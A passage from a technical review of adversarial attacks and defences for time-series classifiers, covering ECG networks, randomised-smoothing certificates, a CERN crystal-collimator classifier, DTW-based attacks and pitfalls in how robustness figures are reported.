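Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints and Channel Activation Suppression*, combine adversarial training with two changes to the network. Small auxiliary classifiers inside the network guess the label and use that guess to scale its internal features, which is meant to suppress features that attacks exploit. The final layers then compute distances. Each unit takes the features $z$ and returns

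$$u(z) = \max_j |z_j - w_j| + b.$$

If every feature changes by at most $\eta$, then $u$ also changes by at most $\eta$, however many such layers are stacked. A function with this property is called 1-Lipschitz. If the winning class scores 2.3 and the next scores 1.9, the label cannot change as long as every feature moves by less than 0.2.

This guarantee applies to the features but not to the electrocardiogram, because the layers that extract the features have no such limit. If they magnify a change fifty times, a change of 0.004 in the recording could be enough to move a feature by 0.2. The design may still make the classifier more stable.

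The headline scores can also hide low accuracy at the largest budgets. Chen and colleagues report 91.03% under PGD on MIT-BIH, which contains heartbeats in five classes, and 83.01% on CPSC2018, which contains longer recordings in nine classes. Each score is the clean accuracy multiplied by the average accuracy over a range of budgets. MIT-BIH had six budgets, from 0.01 to 0.3. If they count equally, a network could be perfect on clean data and at the five smaller budgets, get only 46% right at 0.3, and still score 91%. On CPSC2018, five of the eight budgets were 0.01 or less, on recordings scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

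PGD ran for 100 iterations, a reasonable number, but two parts of the defence's design could still obstruct it. Each distance unit has a gradient only for the feature with the largest difference, so the attack gets little information at each step. The scaling of the features also jumps when an auxiliary classifier changes its prediction. An adaptive attack would try to mislead the auxiliary classifiers directly and use a black-box method to check for examples that PGD misses.

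Networks trained on the same task tend to learn the same fragile features, so one altered series can fool every network in an ensemble. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, propose two ways to reduce this overlap. Decorrelation adds a term to the training loss that penalises features that are linear functions of another network's features. Fourier partitioning filters the recording so that each network receives different frequencies.

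Neither method should hide the gradient. Decorrelation only affects training, and the filters are linear, so an attacker can differentiate through them exactly. Wiedeman and Wang also adapted their attacks to target every network in the ensemble. They used PGD and a smooth attack that avoids the square-wave artefacts PGD leaves in electrocardiograms.

On single-channel recordings from the 2017 PhysioNet challenge, decorrelation improved accuracy under the stronger attacks. Frequency partitioning did not, but it improved the ensemble's estimates of when its predictions might be wrong. Adversarial training helped against all the attacks, and combining it with decorrelation generally worked best. On the 12-channel CPSC2018 recordings, adversarial training again improved robustness but considerably reduced accuracy on clean data. Decorrelation adds much less training time, about 10 minutes on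 top of nearly six hours per network.

The main advantage they claim is in estimating uncertainty. They count a prediction as good if it is correct and certain, or wrong and uncertain. Suppose that, out of 1,000 recordings under attack, an ensemble is correct and certain on 600, correct but uncertain on 100, wrong and uncertain on 200, and wrong but certain on 100. Its accuracy is 70%, but it scores 80% by this measure. The measure is useful in a hospital where a doctor reviews the uncertain cases, but it isn't robust accuracy. It also treats the uncertainty score as a kind of detector, which should be tested against an attack that pushes all the networks to agree on the same wrong label.

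### A guarantee from random noise

All of these results depend on the attacks that people tried. Randomised smoothing avoids this by turning any classifier into one whose prediction provably stays the same for all perturbations within some radius. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every point of the series, classifies many noisy copies, and returns the most common label.

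Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy of $x$ gets that label. If an attacker moves the series by a Euclidean distance $d$, the probability can fall, but not below

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma\big),$$

a bound that Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) set out in *Fortifying Time Series*. Here $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The noisy copies form a cloud around the series, and moving the series moves the cloud. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. With $p = 0.99$, that boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, and the attacker's move brings it $d/\sigma$ standard deviations closer.

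The label cannot change while its probability stays above one half, which gives a certified radius of

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.33 = 1.16$. At worst, an attacker who moves the series by 0.5 can reduce the probability to 91%, and one who moves it by 1.0 can reduce it to 63%.

A radius of 1.16 sounds generous on series with a standard deviation of one, but most attacks in this field change every point. A change of $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ points has a Euclidean size of $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, so the guaranteed change per point is only $r/\sqrt{n}$:

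| Length of series | Guaranteed change at every point |
|---|---|
| 24 | 0.24 |
| 150 | 0.095 |
| 500 | 0.052 |

The same certificate covers a change of up to 1.16 at a single point, so it protects much better against isolated spikes than against small changes everywhere. To cover changes of up to 0.1 at every point of a 500-point series with $p = 0.99$, the noise would need a standard deviation of 0.96, almost as large as that of the series. Most classifiers would have difficulty giving the same prediction 99% of the time under that much noise.

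The defender also has to estimate $p$ by sampling and use a lower bound on it. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can claim only $p \ge 0.993$ with 99.9% confidence. At $\sigma = 0.5$, this limits the radius to 1.23, however robust the classifier is. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises to 1.91. A large certificate therefore takes a lot of computation for every series.

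Making the classifier's predictions more consistent under noise also increases the radius. Suppose its margin on noisy copies is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Then $p = 0.95$ and the radius is 0.83. If averaging several predictions reduces the standard deviation to 0.45, $p$ rises to 0.99 and the radius to 1.11. Self-ensemble smoothing, a 2024 method for time-series classifiers, is designed to achieve this effect without training several networks.

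### A certificate based on the mean

Belkhouja and Doppa propose a certificate that uses a statistic of the series instead of Euclidean distance. They add two kinds of noise to a series, one with zero mean and one with a shifted mean in each channel, and then calculate a bound $\delta$ from how often each label appears. They state that the label stays the same for every series whose channel means are within $\delta$ of the original's.

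That claim is too broad. Most series in the UCR archive have been normalised to a mean of zero, whatever their class. If the claim were true, a single certificate would force the classifier to give all of them the same label. The underlying theorem compares noise around a series with the same noise after a shift. At most, it covers adding a constant to a whole channel, as a badly calibrated sensor might.

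The formula also seems to contain an error. The proof measures how different the two noise distributions are with the Rényi divergence. For two Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and means that differ by $\mu$, this divergence is

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu,$$

where $\alpha$ is a parameter of the divergence. The published proof has $\Sigma$ in place of $\Sigma^{-1}$. For independent noise with a variance of 0.1, this makes the bound ten times too large. It also makes the bound shrink as the noise grows, whereas the radius in ordinary smoothing grows with the noise if $p$ stays the same. Belkhouja and Doppa do report that their certified accuracy falls faster with more noise, although less consistent predictions could also cause this.

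On WISDM, a dataset of human activities, they report 83% accuracy at $\delta = 0$ and a certified bound of at least 1 for about 28% of the series. Neither figure is a reliable lower bound on robustness. The 83% is accuracy under noise with no attack, because $\delta = 0$ allows no shift. The 28% depends on the formula and on label frequencies that their algorithm uses without a margin for sampling error.

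### A certificate for time warping

Liu and colleagues aim for a guarantee against changes that are small in DTW distance. Their method applies to anomaly detection, where a detector scores each window of data and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. They leave classification to future work.

The method first uses smoothing to get a Euclidean radius $r$, then converts $r$ into a DTW radius. In the smoothing step, the detector takes the median score over many noisy copies of the window. The Euclidean radius is again $r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$, where $q$ is the share of noisy scores on the same side of the threshold as the median.

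This conversion uses a band around the series that runs, at each time point, from the lowest to the highest value among the neighbouring points, four on each side by default. Time warping can match a point with any of these neighbours, so changes that stay inside the band may add nothing to the DTW distance, but changes that go outside it add at least their distance from the band.

Let the slack $\Delta_i$ be the largest distance from the series to the edge of its band at point $i$, and let $S = \sqrt{\sum_i \Delta_i^2}$ be the total slack. If $S$ is at least $r$, an attacker might leave the Euclidean radius without leaving the band, and there is no certificate. Otherwise, Liu and colleagues give the DTW radius

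$$e = \sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - S^2} - M,$$

where $M$ is the largest slack at any point.

The published proof wrongly assumes that the attacker does best by leaving the band at a single point. The attacker does better by spreading the excess over all the points, so the argument supports a radius of only $r - S$. For example, if a 50-point series has a slack of 0.1 at every point, then $S = 0.71$. With $r = 1$, the published formula gives a radius of 0.61, but the corrected one gives 0.29. The general approach still works with this correction, but the published radii are too large.

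Some of the radii also look too large for the default settings of $\sigma = 0.5$, 1,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence. No radius should exceed 1.23 with these settings, but the results at $\sigma = 0.5$ include maximum radii of up to 2.35, so those runs must have used other settings or contain an error.

The share of test windows with a non-zero certified radius ranged from 11% to almost 100%, depending on the detector and the dataset. A detector with a high share can still be nearly useless, because a certificate only shows that an answer is stable. On credit-card data, a detector called COUTA had certificates for 99.86% of the windows, but smoothing had lowered its F1 score from 0.192 to 0.003.

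Liu and colleagues also attacked COUTA with a DTW-based method. The smoothed detector kept an F1 score of 0.784 on spacecraft data, compared with 0.672 for a defence with an ordinary Euclidean certificate. The attack's budget was 1.0, while COUTA's mean certified radius on that dataset was 0.057. The proof therefore provides almost no guarantee against this attack, and the result is empirical evidence.

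The method may not transfer well to classification. A 150-point series with a slack of 0.1 at every point has a total slack of 1.22. This exceeds the Euclidean radius of 1.16 from the earlier example, so the series would get no certificate. Series with sharp peaks have much more slack, and those peaks often distinguish the classes.

### What masking cannot fake

A valid smoothing certificate depends only on how often the classifier outputs each label under noise. The proof therefore holds equally for a network with saturated scores, a classifier that rounds its input, ROCKET or 1-NN DTW. Because the proof doesn't use gradients, hiding them does not increase the certified radius.

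The proof and the code still have to be correct, and the problems with the certificates based on means and on time warping show that both need checking. Attacks can help, because a single adversarial example inside a certified radius reveals an error in the proof or the code, unless it results from a sampling error, which the confidence level allows with small probability. The attacker should target the smoothed classifier itself and average gradients over many noise draws, as with any other random defence.

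A certificate also applies only to the kind of change it is defined for. If an attacker moves a spike of height 3 by one time point, two values change by 3 each. The Euclidean distance between the original and altered series is then 4.2, far outside a radius of 1.16, although the two look almost the same. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so a defender who deploys the underlying network without noise loses it.

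Certificates are most informative alongside attacks. If $C$ is the share of test series that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius covering the whole budget, and $R_A$ is its robust accuracy under attack, then the true robustness $R$ satisfies

$$C \le R \le R_A,$$

apart from sampling error. If $C$ is 45% and $R_A$ is 70%, a better proof might raise the lower figure or a better attack might reduce the upper one. Until then, nobody knows whether the remaining 25% of the series are safe.

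## How do preprocessing, perturbation limits and reporting distort the robustness figure?

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robustness only if the threat model permits every adversarial example that the attack finds. Before a deployed classifier receives a series, software usually rescales it and may pad it to a fixed length. An attack that perturbs the series after these steps can produce inputs that no sensor reading could cause, so measured robust accuracy may be too low.

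### A classifier at the Large Hadron Collider

*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory. Stray particles surround the main beam of its Large Hadron Collider and can damage the machine. A bent crystal steers them into an absorber, but only if it is at the right angle. To find that angle, operators rotate the crystal and watch two beam-loss monitors, which measure radiation. When the crystal captures the particles, losses near the crystal usually fall and losses at the absorber peak.

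A convolutional network helps operators find this pattern by labelling sliding windows of the two signals as "channeling" (well aligned), "partial well" (a shallower effect that operators don't want) or "no channeling". Experts labelled 1,689 windows to train and test it, and it classified 93.9% of the 296 test windows correctly. The threat model describes plausible noise rather than sabotage, so an adversarial example here is a case where such noise would change the label. A false "channeling" label could end the search at a poor angle, and missing real channeling wastes beam time.

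Before classification, the software takes each channel in the window, subtracts the channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It then adds zeros at the front until the window has 630 points. Attack libraries normally alter the network's input, which here is the series after both steps.

Fink and colleagues prove that applying the perturbation budget after normalisation always allows some impossible inputs. Every normalised channel has a mean of exactly 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Changing a single value, however slightly, shifts the mean, so the result is not the normalised version of any real window. The proof does not show that every input within the budget is impossible.

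The four-point linear classifier $s = 2x_1 - x_2 + x_3 + x_4$ shows how preprocessing can change whether an attack succeeds. Suppose its software first subtracts the mean of each window. The series $(0.5, -0.2, 0.1, -0.4)$ already has a mean of zero, so its score is still 0.9. With a budget of 0.2, FGSM turned it into $(0.3, 0.0, -0.1, -0.6)$, which scored $-0.1$ and flipped the label. But if a sensor recorded that series, whose mean is $-0.1$, the software would add 0.1 to every point. The result, $(0.4, 0.1, 0.0, -0.5)$, scores 0.2, so the label would stay the same.

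No other change within the budget would work either. Subtracting the mean has the same effect as changing the weights to $(1.25, -1.75, 0.25, 0.25)$. Their absolute values sum to 3.5 instead of 5, so a budget of 0.2 can lower the score by at most 0.7. The attack on the network's input therefore wrongly reported an adversarial example.

The size of this error depends on the shape of the change. Subtracting the mean cancels much of a change that pushes most points in the same direction, but has little effect on one that zigzags. Padding is simpler, because the added zeros cannot be changed in practice. If a window has 200 real readings, an attack that ignores this limit can alter 430 extra points in each channel.

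Attacks on the UCR archive usually alter series that are already normalised. This would not match deployment if the system normalised each new recording, as Fink and colleagues point out for time-series classification in general.

### Putting the preprocessing inside the attack

Fink and colleagues solve the problem with a wrapper, a layer in front of the network that includes the preprocessing and the noise limits. For an original window $x_0$, it computes

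$$\hat{x} = x_0 + \sigma(x_0)\big(\varepsilon^{\text{com}} u^{\text{com}} + \varepsilon^{\text{ind}} u^{\text{ind}}\big), \qquad z = \frac{\hat{x} - \mu(\hat{x})}{\sigma(\hat{x})}\cdot m .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each channel, $m$ sets the padded points to zero, and $z$ goes into the network. The attack changes only $u$, whose entries lie between $-1$ and 1. The library can therefore treat $u$ as the input to an ordinary network, with a limit of 1, and PGD can use exact gradients computed through the normalisation.

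The two parts of $u$ represent two sources of noise. Fluctuations in the beam affect both monitors together, so $u^{\text{com}}$ has one value per time point, shared by both channels. Electronic noise affects each monitor separately, so $u^{\text{ind}}$ has a separate value for each channel at each time point. The main experiments limit the shared part to 0.10 and the separate part to 0.02, in standard deviations of each channel, so one channel can move by up to 0.12, but the changes to the two channels can differ by at most 0.04.

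A plain cap of 0.12 would let one channel rise by 0.12 while the other falls by 0.12. This would probably make the attack much easier, because the network recognises a well-aligned crystal by opposite movements in the two channels.

Fink and colleagues ran PGD with two attack libraries, Foolbox and ART, then passed the altered windows through the real pipeline to see which ones still changed the label:

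| Attack | Library | Robust accuracy reported | After checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wrapper | Foolbox | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Full wrapper | ART | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| Wrapper with the original mean and standard deviation kept fixed | ART | 0.777 | 0.868 |
| Wrapper that lets the attack alter the padding | ART | 0.716 | 0.919 |
| Plain cap, padding and normalisation respected | Foolbox | 0.669 | 0.669 |
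| Plain cap on the normalised input | Foolbox | 0.095 | 0.767 |

In the last row, Foolbox reported successful attacks on 268 of the 296 windows, but only 69 of those attacks passed the check. Anyone who relied on the robustness figure of 0.095 would have judged the network almost useless against this noise, although most of the noise cannot occur.

Checking an attack's results afterwards doesn't fully correct for a flawed attack. When ART could alter the padding, it gave a robust accuracy of 0.716, which was too low. The check raised this to 0.919, which was too high, since ART's attack through the full wrapper reduced accuracy to 0.838. The first attack had relied on changes to the padding and missed real adversarial examples.

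The two plain-cap rows may reflect a more permissive threat model than the intended one. Fink and colleagues describe the check as covering the padding and the limit for each channel, so it may not have enforced the shared part of the noise. That would explain why the plain-cap figures are lower. If all the examples behind the 0.669 did obey the intended noise model, the network's robust accuracy under that model would be at most 0.669, not 0.794.

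The two libraries also gave different results with the same PGD settings and the full wrapper. Foolbox changed the label of 61 windows and ART only 48. Pintor and colleagues found a bug in the PGD code of both libraries that can discard successful examples, but that may not be the cause here. A user who ran only ART would have reported a robustness figure 4.4 points higher for the same network.

In the published figures, a window counts as robust if the attack doesn't change its predicted label, even if that label was already wrong. The network mislabels 18 clean test windows, so the share of windows it labels correctly both before and after the attack could be up to 6 points lower than those figures.

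### Fine-tuning and sliding windows

Fink and colleagues then continued training the network on PGD examples made through the wrapper:

| Budgets (shared, separate) | Original network | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.939 | 0.943 |
| 0.05, 0.01 | 0.872 | 0.919 |
| 0.10, 0.02 | 0.794 | 0.862 |
| 0.20, 0.04 | 0.392 | 0.578 |

The gain at the largest budget is 18.6 points, or 55 windows, far too large to be chance. Fink and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may also have helped on clean data, but that gain is a single window. The network was both trained and tested with PGD, so the robustness gain might be smaller against a different attack. Fink and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous alignment is still challenging, because attacks still succeed.

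Operators follow the predictions as the window slides forward by one reading, so each reading appears in many windows. An attack that treats every window separately can give the same reading a different value in each one, which is impossible because a reading has only one value. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) raises the same objection to attacks on forecasting models, and requires the same change to a timestamp in every overlapping sample.

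Fink and colleagues tested a consistent attack on one scan, searching for a single change to the signals that would mislead the network on windows 190 to 205. The network's predictions there moved smoothly from "channeling" to "partial well". This is only one example, but it shows that errors can persist as the window moves. The share of windows misclassified doesn't show whether the errors are consecutive, which matters because sixteen in a row could hide the correct angle, whereas sixteen scattered over a scan would look like noise to an operator.

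### Smooth changes

The noise model at CERN came from the behaviour of two particular sensors. Most time-series studies have no such model and use the same perturbation limit at every point. *GENADA* lists temporal dependence, smoothness and practical feasibility as constraints that matter more for sequences than for images.

FGSM and BIM tend to change many points by the full amount the cap allows, which leaves visible sawtooth patterns and square waves. The Smooth Gradient Method discourages this by penalising differences between the changes at neighbouring points, $\lambda\sum_t |\delta_t - \delta_{t+1}|$. In its developers' tests with InceptionTime on the 128 UCR datasets, it did about as well as BIM overall, but on almost every dataset it did worse than the same attack without the penalty.

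*Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that optimises a rough change, smooths it with several bell-shaped (Gaussian) filters, and adds the result to the recording. A five-point filter with a standard deviation of one point shrinks a zigzag of ±0.1 to about ±0.002, but leaves a constant shift of 0.1 unchanged. Wiedeman and Wang used the same filters, which are 5 to 19 points wide. At 300 readings a second, the widest covers about 63 milliseconds.

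According to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), the altered recordings fooled the network in 74% of cases, while two clinicians mislabelled 1.4%. The attack needs direct access to the data, which limits who could carry it out.

*ECGadv* (2019) tested whether people notice adversarial changes to electrocardiograms made under a smoothness limit, a Euclidean limit or a combination of the two. Most people found the smooth changes least noticeable, although these received only 59.67% of votes against the combination. Cardiologists gave every altered recording in a small sample the same diagnosis as the original.

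A more recent option is to generate the perturbed recordings with a trained model. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) compares Han and colleagues' smoothing with changes to an encoder's compressed version of the recording, which a decoder turns back into an electrocardiogram. This should keep the results realistic, but the attack is limited to recordings the decoder can produce, so a real disturbance outside that range would go untested.

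### Fast changes in a few places

Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, take almost the opposite view. They argue that people notice low-frequency changes, such as a sudden shift to a new level, but mistake rapid oscillation for noise. Their attack, SFAttack, therefore removes the low frequencies from the perturbation.

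SFAttack also concentrates the change on shapelets, the short stretches of a series that best separate the classes. It finds the best shapelet for each class from the training data. At each step, it scales the gradient inside the shapelet to length 1 and the gradient elsewhere to length 0.1. The shapelet therefore receives about 99% of the change's squared length before the frequency filter is applied.

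Gu and colleagues state a theorem that changing the shapelet raises the loss more than changing another part of the series by the same amount. For small changes, this is true only if the network's gradient is larger inside the shapelet. It may not be, because shapelets come from the data and the network may have learned to rely on other parts of the series.

One attack reportedly has success rates comparable to those of the best existing attacks, with changes about 17.4% smaller in Euclidean size. Smaller changes aren't necessarily harder to notice, because Euclidean size ignores the shape of the change. *ECGadv* provides better evidence because it includes people's judgements, though only of electrocardiograms. Whether people notice a change probably depends on the data. Rapid oscillation is easy to hide in a noisy engine recording but stands out in a recording of a smooth hand movement.

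The 17.4% figure is more informative about the older attacks. Restricting where and how fast a series may change can't reduce the smallest Euclidean change that fools a classifier, because an unrestricted attacker could make the same change. If a restricted attack succeeds with smaller changes, the unrestricted attacks failed to find adversarial examples that were available to them.

Against InceptionTime, the frequency attack by Li and colleagues succeeded on 73.8% of series with a mean change of 0.740. Without the frequency penalty, it succeeded on 73.6%, but with a mean change of 1.060. Robust accuracies measured with weaker attacks may therefore be too high, even under the perturbation limits those attacks were designed for.

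### Changes in timing

A sensor event may also happen slightly early or late. *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) limits the DTW distance instead, which allows local stretching in time. When the spike in the earlier example moves by one time point, the Euclidean distance is 4.2, but the DTW distance is zero if the values around the spike are equal.

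Their attack, DTW-AR, avoids computing the best alignment at every step. It picks a random alignment $P$ and lowers

$$\text{(label loss)} + \alpha_1\, d_P(x, x') - \alpha_2\, d_{\text{diag}}(x, x'),$$

where $d_P$ is the distance under that alignment and $d_{\text{diag}}$ is the distance without any warping. DTW uses the cheapest alignment, so $d_P$ can never be smaller than the DTW distance. The last term rewards the attack for moving far from the original in the ordinary sense, towards series that a Euclidean limit would exclude. Different random alignments also lead to different adversarial examples.

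A theorem in the paper states that, for the same bound, the set of series allowed by DTW contains the whole Euclidean set and more, because the alignments available to DTW include the one with no warping.

Part of the argument for DTW is that ordinary limits can include series from another class, but a DTW limit with the same bound would include those series too. On the WISDM activity data, Belkhouja and colleagues found series from different classes within a distance of 2 of each other, while PGD and FGSM needed a budget of at least 2 to fool the network on more than 70% of series. DTW can avoid this problem only if the attack works with a smaller bound.

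Classifying the altered series with 1-NN DTW is another way to check whether their true class has changed. The Smooth Gradient Method paper did this on about twenty UCR datasets. On three of them, 1-NN DTW put all the altered series in one class, and the paper concluded that the true class had changed. This is weak evidence, because Karim and colleagues showed that attacks can make 1-NN DTW misclassify series too.

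### What robustness under one limit implies about another

A classifier that withstands *every* change under one limit also withstands every change under a narrower one. For a series of $n$ points, this gives:

| Withstands every change | Must also withstand | May still fail against |
|---|---|---|
| Up to ε at each point | Smooth, fast or local changes within the same cap; any change of Euclidean size ε | A single spike above ε; a shift in time |
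| Of Euclidean size r | Changes of up to r/√n at each point | Larger changes spread over all points; a shift in time |
| Within ε and smooth | Only smaller or smoother changes | A zigzag within ε |
| Within ε and fast | Only smaller changes of the same kind | A slow drift within ε |
| Within a DTW bound | Unwarped changes within the same bound | Larger changes in the values |

The table doesn't apply when the only evidence of robustness is that an attack failed. PGD under a per-point cap may miss a smooth adversarial example that lies within the cap and so still counts against the network. Evaluators can therefore use smooth, frequency-limited and shapelet attacks as extra tests of a per-point claim, as long as they clip the perturbations to the cap.

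The DTW-AR experiments fit the table, but the evidence is stronger in one direction. DTW-AR examples fooled networks trained on PGD, FGSM and Carlini-Wagner examples in most cases, even though the attack had no access to those networks. This is convincing evidence that training against ordinary changes doesn't protect against warping. Networks trained on DTW-AR examples resisted PGD and FGSM on almost every dataset, but that test used examples that had fooled the original, undefended network. A PGD attack on the newly trained network might have done much better.

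### Counting the worst case for each series

Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 30 of 100 series and another fools it on a different 30. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, and so does their average. But an attacker can use whichever attack works on each series, and only 40 series withstand both, so robust accuracy against the two attacks together is 40%.

Published tables usually give one accuracy for each attack, which isn't enough to calculate this figure. The lowest accuracy is only an upper bound on it. In the CERN study, Foolbox changed the labels of 61 windows and ART changed the labels of 48. The combined figure is 79.4% if ART's windows were all among Foolbox's, and 63.2% if none were. A list of the series on which each attack fooled the model would give the exact figure.

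The same applies to random restarts of one attack. Series that the classifier mislabels before any attack should count as failures.

### Small test sets

A defence that survives every attack on a test set of 30 series may still fail often on new ones. If its true failure rate under the attack is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 independent series is $(1-p)^{30}$. With $p = 0.095$ this chance is 5%, so a perfect result is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. When none of $n$ series fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is approximately $3/n$, which is about 1% for 296 series.

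Figures in the middle of the range are even less certain. A robust accuracy of 50% on Beef, which has 30 test series, has a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The margin for the CERN network's 79.4% is about 5 points.

These margins apply to a single trained network. Retraining from different starting weights can also change its robustness, so a comparison of two defences should use several trained copies of each. It should test both on the same series and report how many series only one of them classified correctly. A difference of one series, like the gain on clean data at CERN, is too small to show an improvement.

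### Averages over datasets

A mean over the UCR archive can hide complete failures. Suppose a defence keeps 70% accuracy on 115 of the 128 datasets and drops to zero on the other 13. Its mean is 62.9%, almost the same as that of a defence with 63% on every dataset. Someone choosing a defence for one kind of sensor would need to know which of the two patterns lay behind the mean. In one of their experiments, Li and colleagues rescaled the results for each dataset because attack success varied so much between datasets.

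The mean also depends on whether each dataset or each series gets equal weight. If a classifier keeps 90% accuracy under attack on a dataset with 30 test series and 30% on one with 3,000, the mean over datasets is 60%, but 31% of all the series are still classified correctly. Either figure can be useful, as long as the paper states which one it reports.

Publishing the result for every dataset avoids both problems. A short summary could give the median, the lowest figure and the number of datasets where robust accuracy is below what always predicting the same class would achieve.

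### Curves and code

Reporting robust accuracy at a single perturbation budget can also mislead. In the CERN study, fine-tuning improved robust accuracy by 4.7 points at the smallest budget and 18.6 points at the largest. The original network lost only 8 points when the budget doubled from 0.05 to 0.10, then another 40 when it doubled again to 0.20. Plotting accuracy from a budget of zero up to one where the attack always succeeds shows where such a drop begins and makes several warning signs of gradient masking easy to see.

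A second curve should show accuracy against the number of attack steps, and a randomised defence also needs a curve of accuracy against the number of random draws per step. These curves show whether accuracy had levelled off before the evaluator stopped. AutoAttack does not replace them, because its settings are fixed.

To run these checks, other people need the trained weights, the preprocessing, the train-test split and the units of the perturbation limit, as well as the attack code. The units matter because a limit of one raw unit is 0.01 standard deviations for a channel with a standard deviation of 100 units, but a full standard deviation for a channel with a standard deviation of 1.

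It would also help to release the altered series as the sensor would have recorded them. Another group could then pass them through the deployed pipeline, confirm that each is within the budget, and count the failures without rerunning the attack. A group with a new attack could add its successes to the old ones series by series.
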